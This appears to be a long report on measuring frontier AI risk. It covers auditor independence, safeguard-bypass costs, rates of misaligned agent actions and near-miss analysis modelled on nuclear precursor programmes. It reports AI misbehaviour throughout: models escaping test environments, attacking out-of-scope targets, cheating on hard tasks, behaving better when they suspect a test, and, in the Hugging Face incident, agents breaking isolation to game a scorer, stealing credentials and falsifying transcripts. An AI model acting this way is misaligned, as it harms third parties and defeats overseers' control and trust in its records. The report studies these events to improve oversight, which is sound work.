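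The Forecasting Research Institute adds that there may be no question whose answer would settle such a large dispute, because people who expected the answer to change their minds would already disagree less. The dispute over the 10-inch pipe was easier to resolve because the organisers could specify the length. A decision-maker would do better to keep both figures than to average them, and to ask whether they lead to different actions. The two figures may sometimes lead to the same action, since many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

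### Companies' interest in low estimates

The engineers in the ASSURANCE project had no obvious reason to prefer a low estimate, but a company that wants to release a model has one. Koessler and colleagues point out that a fixed risk threshold strengthens this incentive, because the company can no longer respond to a high estimate by calling the risk acceptable. The incentive is strongest when the company compares the estimate directly with the risk threshold. It is weaker when the estimate only helps to set a capability threshold, because the effect on any one release is less obvious.

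A biased assessor can greatly lower a risk estimate by making small changes to each step. Suppose a risk model for a biological attack has five steps, and the assessor lowers the probability of each by a fifth, which few reviewers would notice. The total probability falls to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its proper value. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, which makes this harder. But if all five assessors work for the AI company, they may all be biased in the same direction, and the total could still be about a third of what it should be.

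Outside assessors reduce that danger unless the company can choose among them after seeing their results. Suppose honest teams differ so much that 30% of them would put a model's risk below the limit. A company that hires one team has a 30% chance of getting an estimate below the limit. If it hires three and publishes only the lowest estimate, the chance rises to 66%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also proposes that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Requiring companies to publish every estimate they commission would remove most of the advantage of hiring several teams.

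A regulator could also make its own estimate. Koessler and colleagues think this may be necessary to enforce a risk threshold, although regulators could begin by requiring companies to explain their estimates in detail. The regulator has no product to sell, but it would need a lot of expertise and would depend on the company for information about the model.

### Outside reviews and embedded evaluators

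So far, outsiders have mostly reviewed companies' arguments. This can be worthwhile, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and disputed the support for one of the February ratings. But a reviewer who starts with the company's rating and reasons may stay close to them. It would be a stronger test if reviewers made their own estimates before seeing the company's.

Reviewers are also limited by what they are allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet has the technical or organisational means for this.

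In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal. These reasons are sound, but Apollo has an interest in the argument because it evaluates AI models and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

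Anthropic was the first to act, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block publication and can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

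Financial independence is a weaker point. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

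OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. The assessors' access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

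### A design for an AI exercise

Embedded evaluators could supply the evidence for an exercise like ASSURANCE. An organiser with no stake in the result would choose one AI model and one scenario, such as ransomware attacks on companies with fewer than 250 employees in one country over the next twelve months. To avoid another "catastrophic rupture", the organiser would specify whether damage includes lost business as well as ransoms, which safeguards are switched on, and which other AI models criminals can already use.

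Six or seven teams would take part, including the company, a regulator and several outside groups, and each would receive the same pay whatever its estimate. All would receive the same test results, usage data and records of attempted misuse. If one team asked the company a question, every team would get the answer. Each team would then send the organiser a sealed estimate before seeing any of the others. The estimate would include a range, a figure for each factor in the risk model and a list of assumptions.

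The organiser would open the estimates together and compare them factor by factor. Suppose Team A expects $4 million of damage a year and Team B expects $120 million, 30 times as much. Team B's figures are twice as high for the number of attackers, 1.5 times as high for attempts, twice as high for the chance of success and 5 times as high for the damage from each attack. The damage figures differ because Team A counted only ransoms. Once Team A also counts lost business, its estimate rises to $20 million and the gap shrinks to a factor of 6. If the limit were $10 million, the teams would now agree that the risk was too high, although they would still disagree about its size.

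The organiser would publish every team's estimates from both rounds, with the reason for each large difference, because an average alone would hide the differences that the exercise was meant to reveal. Only the regulator would receive details that could help an attacker. The published account would also need an expiry condition, such as a major update to the model, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

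Giving every team the same evidence makes their estimates easier to compare, but it also exposes them all to any errors in that evidence, such as a company test result that understates the model's hacking ability. At least one team should therefore have the access and time to run its own tests, and should seal its estimate before seeing the company's results.

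## Collecting data on risk factors

Teams would disagree less about a risk if they could measure more of the factors in their risk models. Most measurements so far are of the AI models, because companies and government institutes can test a model whenever they like. They have much less data on the people who might misuse the models and on the defences of likely targets.

| Risk factor | What it helps to estimate | Ways to measure it | Who has the data |
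|---|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Test tasks, practice networks, trials with volunteers | AI companies, government institutes, outside testers |
| Actions outside the model's instructions | Number of harmful actions that nobody asked for | Harmful actions per thousand tasks | The company running the model |
| Strength of safeguards | Share of misuse attempts that get useful help | Time or money that experts need to defeat them | AI companies, government institutes, outside testers |
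| People who would misuse the model | Number of attackers and attempts | Banned accounts, police and intelligence records | AI companies for their own users, governments for the rest |
| Society's defences | Chance that later steps succeed, and the damage | Surveys of security practices, time taken to repair software or detect an outbreak | Governments, insurers, security companies, hospitals |

Harmful actions that an AI takes without being asked need a different kind of risk model, because there are no attackers to count. The modeller multiplies the number of tasks the AI performs by the share that include a harmful action, the chance that nobody stops it, and the damage it does. Murray and colleagues point out that an ability that causes little concern alone may become dangerous in combination with another, so a company that tests each ability separately can miss the danger.

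### What models can do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 frontier systems. One measure is how long an expert would need for the cyber tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. This rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

The measure is reaching its limit. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set. Without harder tasks, the test cannot measure further gains in ability, so a risk estimate based on it would stay flat while the risk grew.

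The institute also uses simulated networks, which are closer to the steps in a risk model. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. But the institute cautions that its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against real companies' defended systems.

In biology, the institute found that non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with those using only the internet. If 20% of non-experts could write such a plan with the internet alone, about 54% could with AI. But a written plan is only one step, and many novices would fail when they tried to carry it out.

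### The laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues' forecasters tried to predict the results of a trial that measured this practical step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the 153 novices worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Some of the novices could use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests.

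Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Only nine people succeeded, 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those without, so language models could have multiplied the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62 (the 95% range). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

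The results for the smaller steps were more informative. In the group with language models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of that group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks in the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main outcome would have been. But a risk modeller should use 1.4 and its range rather than assume the models had no effect.

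The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. It has published few details of those studies, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

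The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. Registering the outcome in advance and hiding group assignments from the judges also reduced the risk of bias.

The trial's results began to go out of date before it ended. Participants did not get GPT-5 until session 28 of 39 or Claude Opus 4.1 until session 35, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Researchers could repeat the cell-growing task with each new generation of models and run the full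 trial less often.

### How well safeguards hold

Testers at the AI Security Institute work with AI companies and pose as attackers. They record how long an expert needs to find a general way round a model's safeguards. For biological misuse, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The testers eventually succeeded against every system they tried.

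Two systems are too few to establish a trend for the whole industry. The institute found that simple attacks still worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. Safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are cheap to remove.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get round the safeguards of four leading models. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, FAR.AI found no general way round the safeguards for less than an estimated $14,000. An average of the four costs would be misleading, because attackers can choose the model that costs least to attack, provided it is good enough for their purpose. A company estimating the uplift from its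 own model needs that model's figure, while a government estimating national risk should pay most attention to the model with the weakest safeguards.

Measurements in hours or dollars don't give the probability that a risk model needs. A modeller still has to guess how many attackers would keep trying for seven hours, and how much longer a novice would take than an expert. Expert time also becomes a worse measure as software takes over the work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. A successful attack on the safeguards doesn't always mean more risk, because the model's answer to a forbidden question may be wrong or may be one that a novice can't use.

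### How often models act outside their instructions

A count of misaligned actions is useful only alongside the exposure, meaning the amount of use the count covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after the model did things that earlier tests had missed. It gives examples but not the number of actions or tasks, so readers can't calculate a rate.

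OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both numbers, although they come from a simulation rather than live use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, continue each task from the same point. Another language model imitated the software tools' replies. An automatic monitor flagged misaligned actions and classed an action as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object, such as deleting stored data without asking.

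| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a serious flag | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks per serious flag | 743 | 1,595 |
| Tasks with a less serious flag | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The difference in serious flags is too large to be mainly due to chance. But at Astra's rate, a company that ran a million similar tasks a month should still expect about 630 serious flags. If the newer model's lower rate led staff to give it more than twice as many tasks, the total number of flags would rise.

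The monitor may also have missed a larger share of Astra's misaligned actions than of Sol's. It relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's. The true numbers would then be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and the improvement would almost disappear. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the written reasoning, so this problem is probably worse for subtle actions.

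Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This is some reassurance, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. In its own tests, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

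The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In a simulated hacking exercise by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. To turn such results into a risk estimate, a modeller would need to know how often real users leave the limits unstated.

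A company can also improve a test result without reducing the risk by the same amount. In another OpenAI test, models faced very hard hacking problems and had a chance to cheat by attacking a nearby system. Sol made a substantial attempt to do so in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt was not encouraged by this kind of drop to nearly zero. A model might learn to avoid a known kind of cheating but still be willing to cheat in other ways. OpenAI says that it did not build training tasks to match this test, but it did penalise cheating elsewhere, and it accepts that a zero here is weak evidence about other situations. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new tests after training has finished, as OpenAI did for some of its other tests.

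Even a real fall in the rate of serious actions may not reduce harm if people check the AI's work less carefully. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated good experiences can lead people to trust AI more than they should. Suppose the rate of serious actions fell from 0.135% to 0.063%, but the share that staff caught in time fell from 90% to 60%. The rate of uncaught actions would rise from about 0.014% to 0.025%. A company should therefore measure how often its staff catch these actions as well as how often its models take them.

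### What companies and governments each know

Companies know most about how people use their models, and governments know most about attackers, so neither can fill in a whole risk model alone.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, noted in late 2025 that Anthropic published the number of accounts it had banned for misuse and that OpenAI regularly described the malicious groups it had removed. But the number of bans is an unreliable measure of misuse, because a company that hired twice as many investigators would probably ban more accounts even if the number of criminals stayed the same.

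Police records could help correct for this. Suppose a company has banned 40 criminal groups, and police know of 100 groups that have used its model. If 16 groups are on both lists, the company has caught 16% of the groups the police know about. If it has caught the same share of all criminal groups that have used its model, its 40 bans imply a total of about 250. The estimate would be too low if careless groups are more likely to end up on both lists, but neither the company nor the police could make it without the other's data.

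Companies have begun to share information with each other. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Outsiders couldn't tell how the companies were using the agreement. It can help one company learn from an attack on another, but because all the signatories are companies, it doesn't by itself give them what governments know about attackers.

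Government institutes are better placed to connect the two kinds of knowledge. The AI Security Institute, part of a British government department, tests models in voluntary collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it agreed to share findings with its Australian counterpart. Because it tests many companies' models, it can compare their safeguards, which no single company could do. But it publishes some of these results without naming the models, so outside risk modellers can't always use them.

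The institute also measures how much time defenders have to prepare. It found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Once an ability appears in an open-weight model, a company's safeguards on its own model do much less to keep that ability from attackers. A government could compare the gap with how long hospitals or water companies take to repair their software, which AI companies are unlikely to know.

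Governments may not want to reveal which groups they are watching, but they could confidentially give a company's risk team a range for the number of active groups and update it every few months. In return, the company could report how many misuse attempts it had found and how much usage it had searched. Both sides could then use these numbers in a risk model without exchanging names or customers' conversations.

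### Choosing what to measure first

Modellers can find which factor contributes most to the uncertainty by squaring the logarithm of each factor's possible error and comparing the results. Suppose the estimate for the chance of success could be 10 times too high or too low, and the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage could each be 1.5 times too high or too low. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and its square is 5.30. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, and its square is 0.16. If the errors are independent, the squares for the four factors can be added. They total about 5.8, and the chance of success accounts for about 91% of that.

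The total estimate in this example is uncertain by a factor of about 11. Knowing the number of attackers exactly would reduce that only to 10.7, and knowing all three smaller factors exactly would reduce it to 10. Narrowing the uncertainty in the chance of success from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would reduce the total uncertainty to a factor of 3.7.

The reduced uncertainty could be enough to settle a decision. If the best estimate is $50 million of damage a year and the limit is $10 million, an uncertainty of a factor of 11 gives a range of $4.5 million to $550 million, so the damage could be above or below the limit. If the measurement doesn't change the best estimate, the new range is $14 million to $184 million, which is entirely above the limit.

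Modellers also have to consider how much a measurement is likely to narrow the range, and what it will cost. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 people, and still left the effect on its main outcome uncertain by a factor of about 3.3 in either direction. For the effect on a typical task, the combined analysis of all five tasks reduced that factor to about 1.9. A trial designed around intermediate steps might therefore give a modeller more information for the same money, if those steps predict success at the whole job.

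When all the factors contribute about equally, as in SaferAI's cyber study, it makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to measure. That may be the number of attackers, if a government already has the records and is willing to share a range.

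## Learning from near misses

A near miss shows how several factors in a risk model combine in a real event, which a company might not learn from measuring each factor separately. To use near misses in a risk estimate, analysts have to decide which events count as near misses and how close each one came to causing serious harm.

### Faults, near misses and harm

Suppose a company lets an AI agent make payments, and an alarm warns staff of any transfer above $1 million. If staff discover that the alarm was off for a week, during which the agent made only small payments, they have found a fault. If the agent tries to send $50 million to a stranger and a clerk cancels the transfer in time, the company has had a near miss. If $20,000 goes to the wrong account and nobody gets it back, the company has had an incident with harm.

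Some near misses also cause harm. Intruders who steal $200,000 from a payment network cause small-scale harm, but the theft is also a near miss for a billion-dollar loss if they could easily have taken that much.

Nuclear engineers use the broader term "precursor". The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) applies it to any event or situation that would have led to serious harm if a few conditions had been slightly different. By that definition the alarm that was off for a week is a precursor too, because a wrong transfer during that week might have gone through.

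### How US nuclear regulators analyse precursors

The NRC has analysed precursors since 1979. For each one, it estimates the chance that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process. Plants must report certain events by law, and a contractor reviews 100 to 200 of these reports in full each year. The contractor screens out about 85% of them. An analyst then looks at the rest and analyses in detail those that still seem serious.

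In the detailed analysis, the analyst adjusts a risk model of the plant to match the event, marking the equipment that failed as failed but leaving the equipment that worked at its usual probability of failing. Suppose a storm cuts off power to a plant and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The second generator worked, but the analyst still estimates how often it would fail in such a storm.

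If staff find broken equipment but no emergency occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. Suppose the yearly chance of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000, and would be 26 in 100,000 with a generator out of order. A generator that was broken for one month added a twelfth of the difference, or 2 in 100,000. The NRC classifies the results as follows:

| Chance of core damage | Classification |
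|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not a precursor |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or more | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor |

A second analyst checks each result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress and has set itself a target of none per year.

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's 2024 list dates from 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cooling water had leaked through cracks in the reactor's lid, and the boric acid in it had eaten a hole through the steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. Debris could also have blocked the emergency cooling system after a leak, and its pumps might have failed. The NRC analysed these faults together, even though staff had discovered them on different dates, because each made the others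 more dangerous. It put the chance of core damage at 0.6%, six times the cut-off for a significant precursor. The lining held, so the event would not appear in a count of accidents.

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama came much closer to damaging the core. It disabled many safety systems, and workers had to improvise to keep the core cool. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC later estimated a 39% chance that another fire disabling as much equipment would damage the core.

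### Adding up the near misses

Analysts can add up the probabilities from many events to estimate how often accidents should happen. In this invented example, a company defines an accident as an AI agent causing at least $10 million of damage, and records 43 near misses in two years:

| Near miss | Number | Chance that each would have ended in an accident | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment, with several safeguards still in place | 40 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
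| An agent gets into a payment system, with one safeguard still in place | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Total over two years** | **43** | | **0.19** |

That is about 0.095 accidents a year, or one every ten or eleven years. Counting only accidents would give an estimate of zero, and two years without an accident rule out only rates above 1.5 a year at the 95% confidence level.

The sum is more precise because it uses extra information from the analysts, and it is only as accurate as that information. The three serious events account for 79% of the total. If each event's chance of becoming an accident was really 0.01, the estimate would fall to 0.035 accidents a year, and if it was 0.2, the estimate would rise to 0.32. The company should therefore spend most of its effort analysing those three events.

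*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts in the NRC's precursor programme first reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated that severe core damage would occur 2.3 times per 1,000 years of reactor operation, more than 40 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a core melt. The precursors from 1980 and 1981 gave a rate about 14 times lower than those from the 1970s. Sattison attributes the drop partly to safety improvements, but he warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports because the NRC repeatedly changed its risk models and its rules for selecting events.

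A sum can also be too low because analysts leave events out. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or too little was known about them.

A risk estimate based on near misses can also be too high if analysts count the same danger twice. Suppose 1,000 attacks each face two independent safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. The expected number of attacks that get past both is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1. About ten attacks will get past each safeguard. If the analysts give each of these 20 failures a 1% chance of ending in an accident, they get 0.2, twice the correct figure.

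Precursor analysis can be useful even when the total is doubtful. It shows which events came closest to an accident and which safeguards prevented one. It can also reveal paths to harm that nobody thought to include in the risk model. Sattison points out that if analysts can't fit a noteworthy event into their risk model, the model may be inadequate.

### Good news and bad news

Near misses also provide evidence about individual safeguards. Suppose a company believes that its monitoring system misses one dangerous action in ten, and gives this belief the same weight as ten past cases. The system then misses four of the next 20 dangerous actions, but other safeguards stop all four. Combining the earlier belief with the new cases gives five misses in 30, so the company should now expect the system to miss about 17% of dangerous actions.

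The result depends on how confident the company was beforehand. If its original belief had carried the weight of 100 cases, the new figure would be 14 misses in 120, or about 12%. The company should therefore write down this weight before it sees the results. It also needs a record of the 16 successes.

If the monitoring system was the only safeguard left in the three serious events, and the analysts had assumed that it missed 10% of dangerous actions, the new failure rate raises each event's chance of becoming an accident from 0.05 to about 0.083. The company should then expect 0.145 accidents a year instead of 0.095.

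A near miss is bad news because a dangerous situation arose, but it is also good news because something stopped it. The risk analysts Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh made this point in 1990 about precursors to nuclear accidents. Adding up near misses captures only the bad news, because each one increases the total. To account for the good news, analysts also have to lower their estimate of a safeguard's failure rate when it works.

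The overall effect can go either way. Suppose a company expects two dangerous actions a year and gives that belief the weight of one year's experience. It expects its monitoring system to miss 10%, again with the weight of ten cases. The table shows what it should believe after a year in which the system stopped every dangerous action:

| | Expected dangerous actions per year | Chance that the system misses one | Expected accidents per year |
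|---|---|---|---|
| Before the year | 2 | 10% | 0.20 |
| After 3 actions, all stopped | 2.5 | 7.7% | 0.19 |
| After 6 actions, all stopped | 4 | 6.3% | 0.25 |

The risk estimate falls slightly after three actions but rises after six. By then the company has learned that dangerous actions are twice as common as it thought, and this outweighs the system's better record.

The calculation assumes that the monitoring system stopped the dangerous actions. If an agent's transfer failed only because the bank was closed, the company should count it as a dangerous action but not as a success for the system. Success in stopping simple actions is also weak evidence of how well the system would stop harder ones.

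### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

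Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks they could not complete honestly. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, they had misunderstood the scorer, and the attack did not improve their results.

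The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and that most of their attempts failed. The incident therefore caused limited harm and was a near miss for a more harmful one.

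Several safeguards could have stopped the agents earlier:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Failed in May, and again in July after repairs |
| Staff reporting early signs of trouble | Partly failed: one team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know how serious they were |
| Repairs in early July | Helped briefly: they cleared the message board, but agents had rebuilt it by 8 July |
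| Automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running on these tests |
| Protections used in OpenAI's products | Not applied to these tests |
| The agents' own refusal to take part | Held for some agents, but over 90% of those active on the board during the main attack joined it |
| Hugging Face's defences | Failed to keep the agents out, but the company detected and stopped the activity |
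| OpenAI's security alerts | Detected the agents on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face |

This kind of list is useful because failed safeguards need different remedies from missing ones. OpenAI's isolation failed, so the company should raise its estimate of how often isolation fails. Its monitoring of the models' reasoning wasn't running, so the incident provides no direct evidence of how often that monitoring misses dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for, so the system's success on these records is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar incident.

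OpenAI also had several chances to learn before July. Its timeline shows an agent leaving a message for others on 12 May, unintended internet access on 26 May, and agents gaining administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. The company then treated an outage in early July as a security problem and restarted the tests after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. Routine analysis of near misses might have connected them, because analysts would have had to ask what each one could have led to. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

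### The probabilities that nobody has

To analyse the Hugging Face incident as the NRC would, OpenAI would have to specify the accident it was worried about, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, and then estimate how often an incident like this one would lead to it. Analysts studying a power cut at a reactor have failure rates for the pumps and generators, but nobody knows how likely agents with this much access are to damage systems instead of searching them or to get into a hospital or a power company, or how likely the victim is to notice in time.

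One analyst might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 20. On the NRC's scale, the lower estimate would make the incident an important precursor, and the higher one would be 50 times the cut-off for a significant precursor. The analysts would disagree by a factor of 500 but could still agree that the incident deserved a full investigation. But a yearly total based on their estimates would not be useful, because this one event could outweigh all the others.

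The analysts would also need to count the incident as one event, not 700. The agents shared information and took instructions from one another, so their decisions weren't independent. Many probably wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face if they hadn't found the message board.

The evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked, though only on a small scale. An AI company can't assume that its records of a near miss are accurate if the AI involved could change them.

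Smaller events can be easier to analyse. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got past network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it manually. The company can count this as one success for the alert and one failure for the automatic stop. If it had previously expected the stop to fail in one case out of ten, and gave that estimate as much weight as ten observed cases, it should now expect two failures in 11, or 18%.

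### Sorting tens of thousands of cases

Few events will get an investigation as thorough as the one into the Hugging Face incident. In September, Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which AI models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) adds that the cases came from tests and real use, and included failed and successful attempts. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. These details come from unnamed sources, so the total is uncertain.

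The public knows about very few of these cases. OpenAI had disclosed six examples of unexpected or concerning behaviour by mid-September, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents at the major AI developers. METR wants companies to track all such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.

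The NRC's first analysts faced a similar number of reports and found that less than 1% were precursors. If the same share applied to 20,000 AI cases, about 170 would need a detailed analysis, which a large company could manage. But nuclear plants report events in a standard format, and the NRC has inspectors at every plant who can spot missing reports. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company is working through "petabytes of agent activity logs". A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so software will have to do most of the initial sorting.

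Companies need to separate misbehaviour that testers provoked from misbehaviour in ordinary work. In one set of tests, Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. A million such runs would produce about 15,000 escape attempts without showing how often the model would try to escape in normal use. Provoked cases can still help a company estimate how often its safeguards fail, but it shouldn't add them to a yearly total of near misses.

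In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) suggests that before releasing a model, a company should set out its reasons for believing the model is safe, and then treat any event that weakens one of those reasons as an incident. For example, if the company had claimed that its agents couldn't reach the internet during tests, a single agent that got online would count even if it did nothing harmful there. A thousand refused requests for dangerous advice would not count if the company had expected users to make them. This is a useful test of which cases matter, but it depends on the company having listed the right claims, so reviewers should also be free, as the NRC's are, to select events that don't affect any of those claims.

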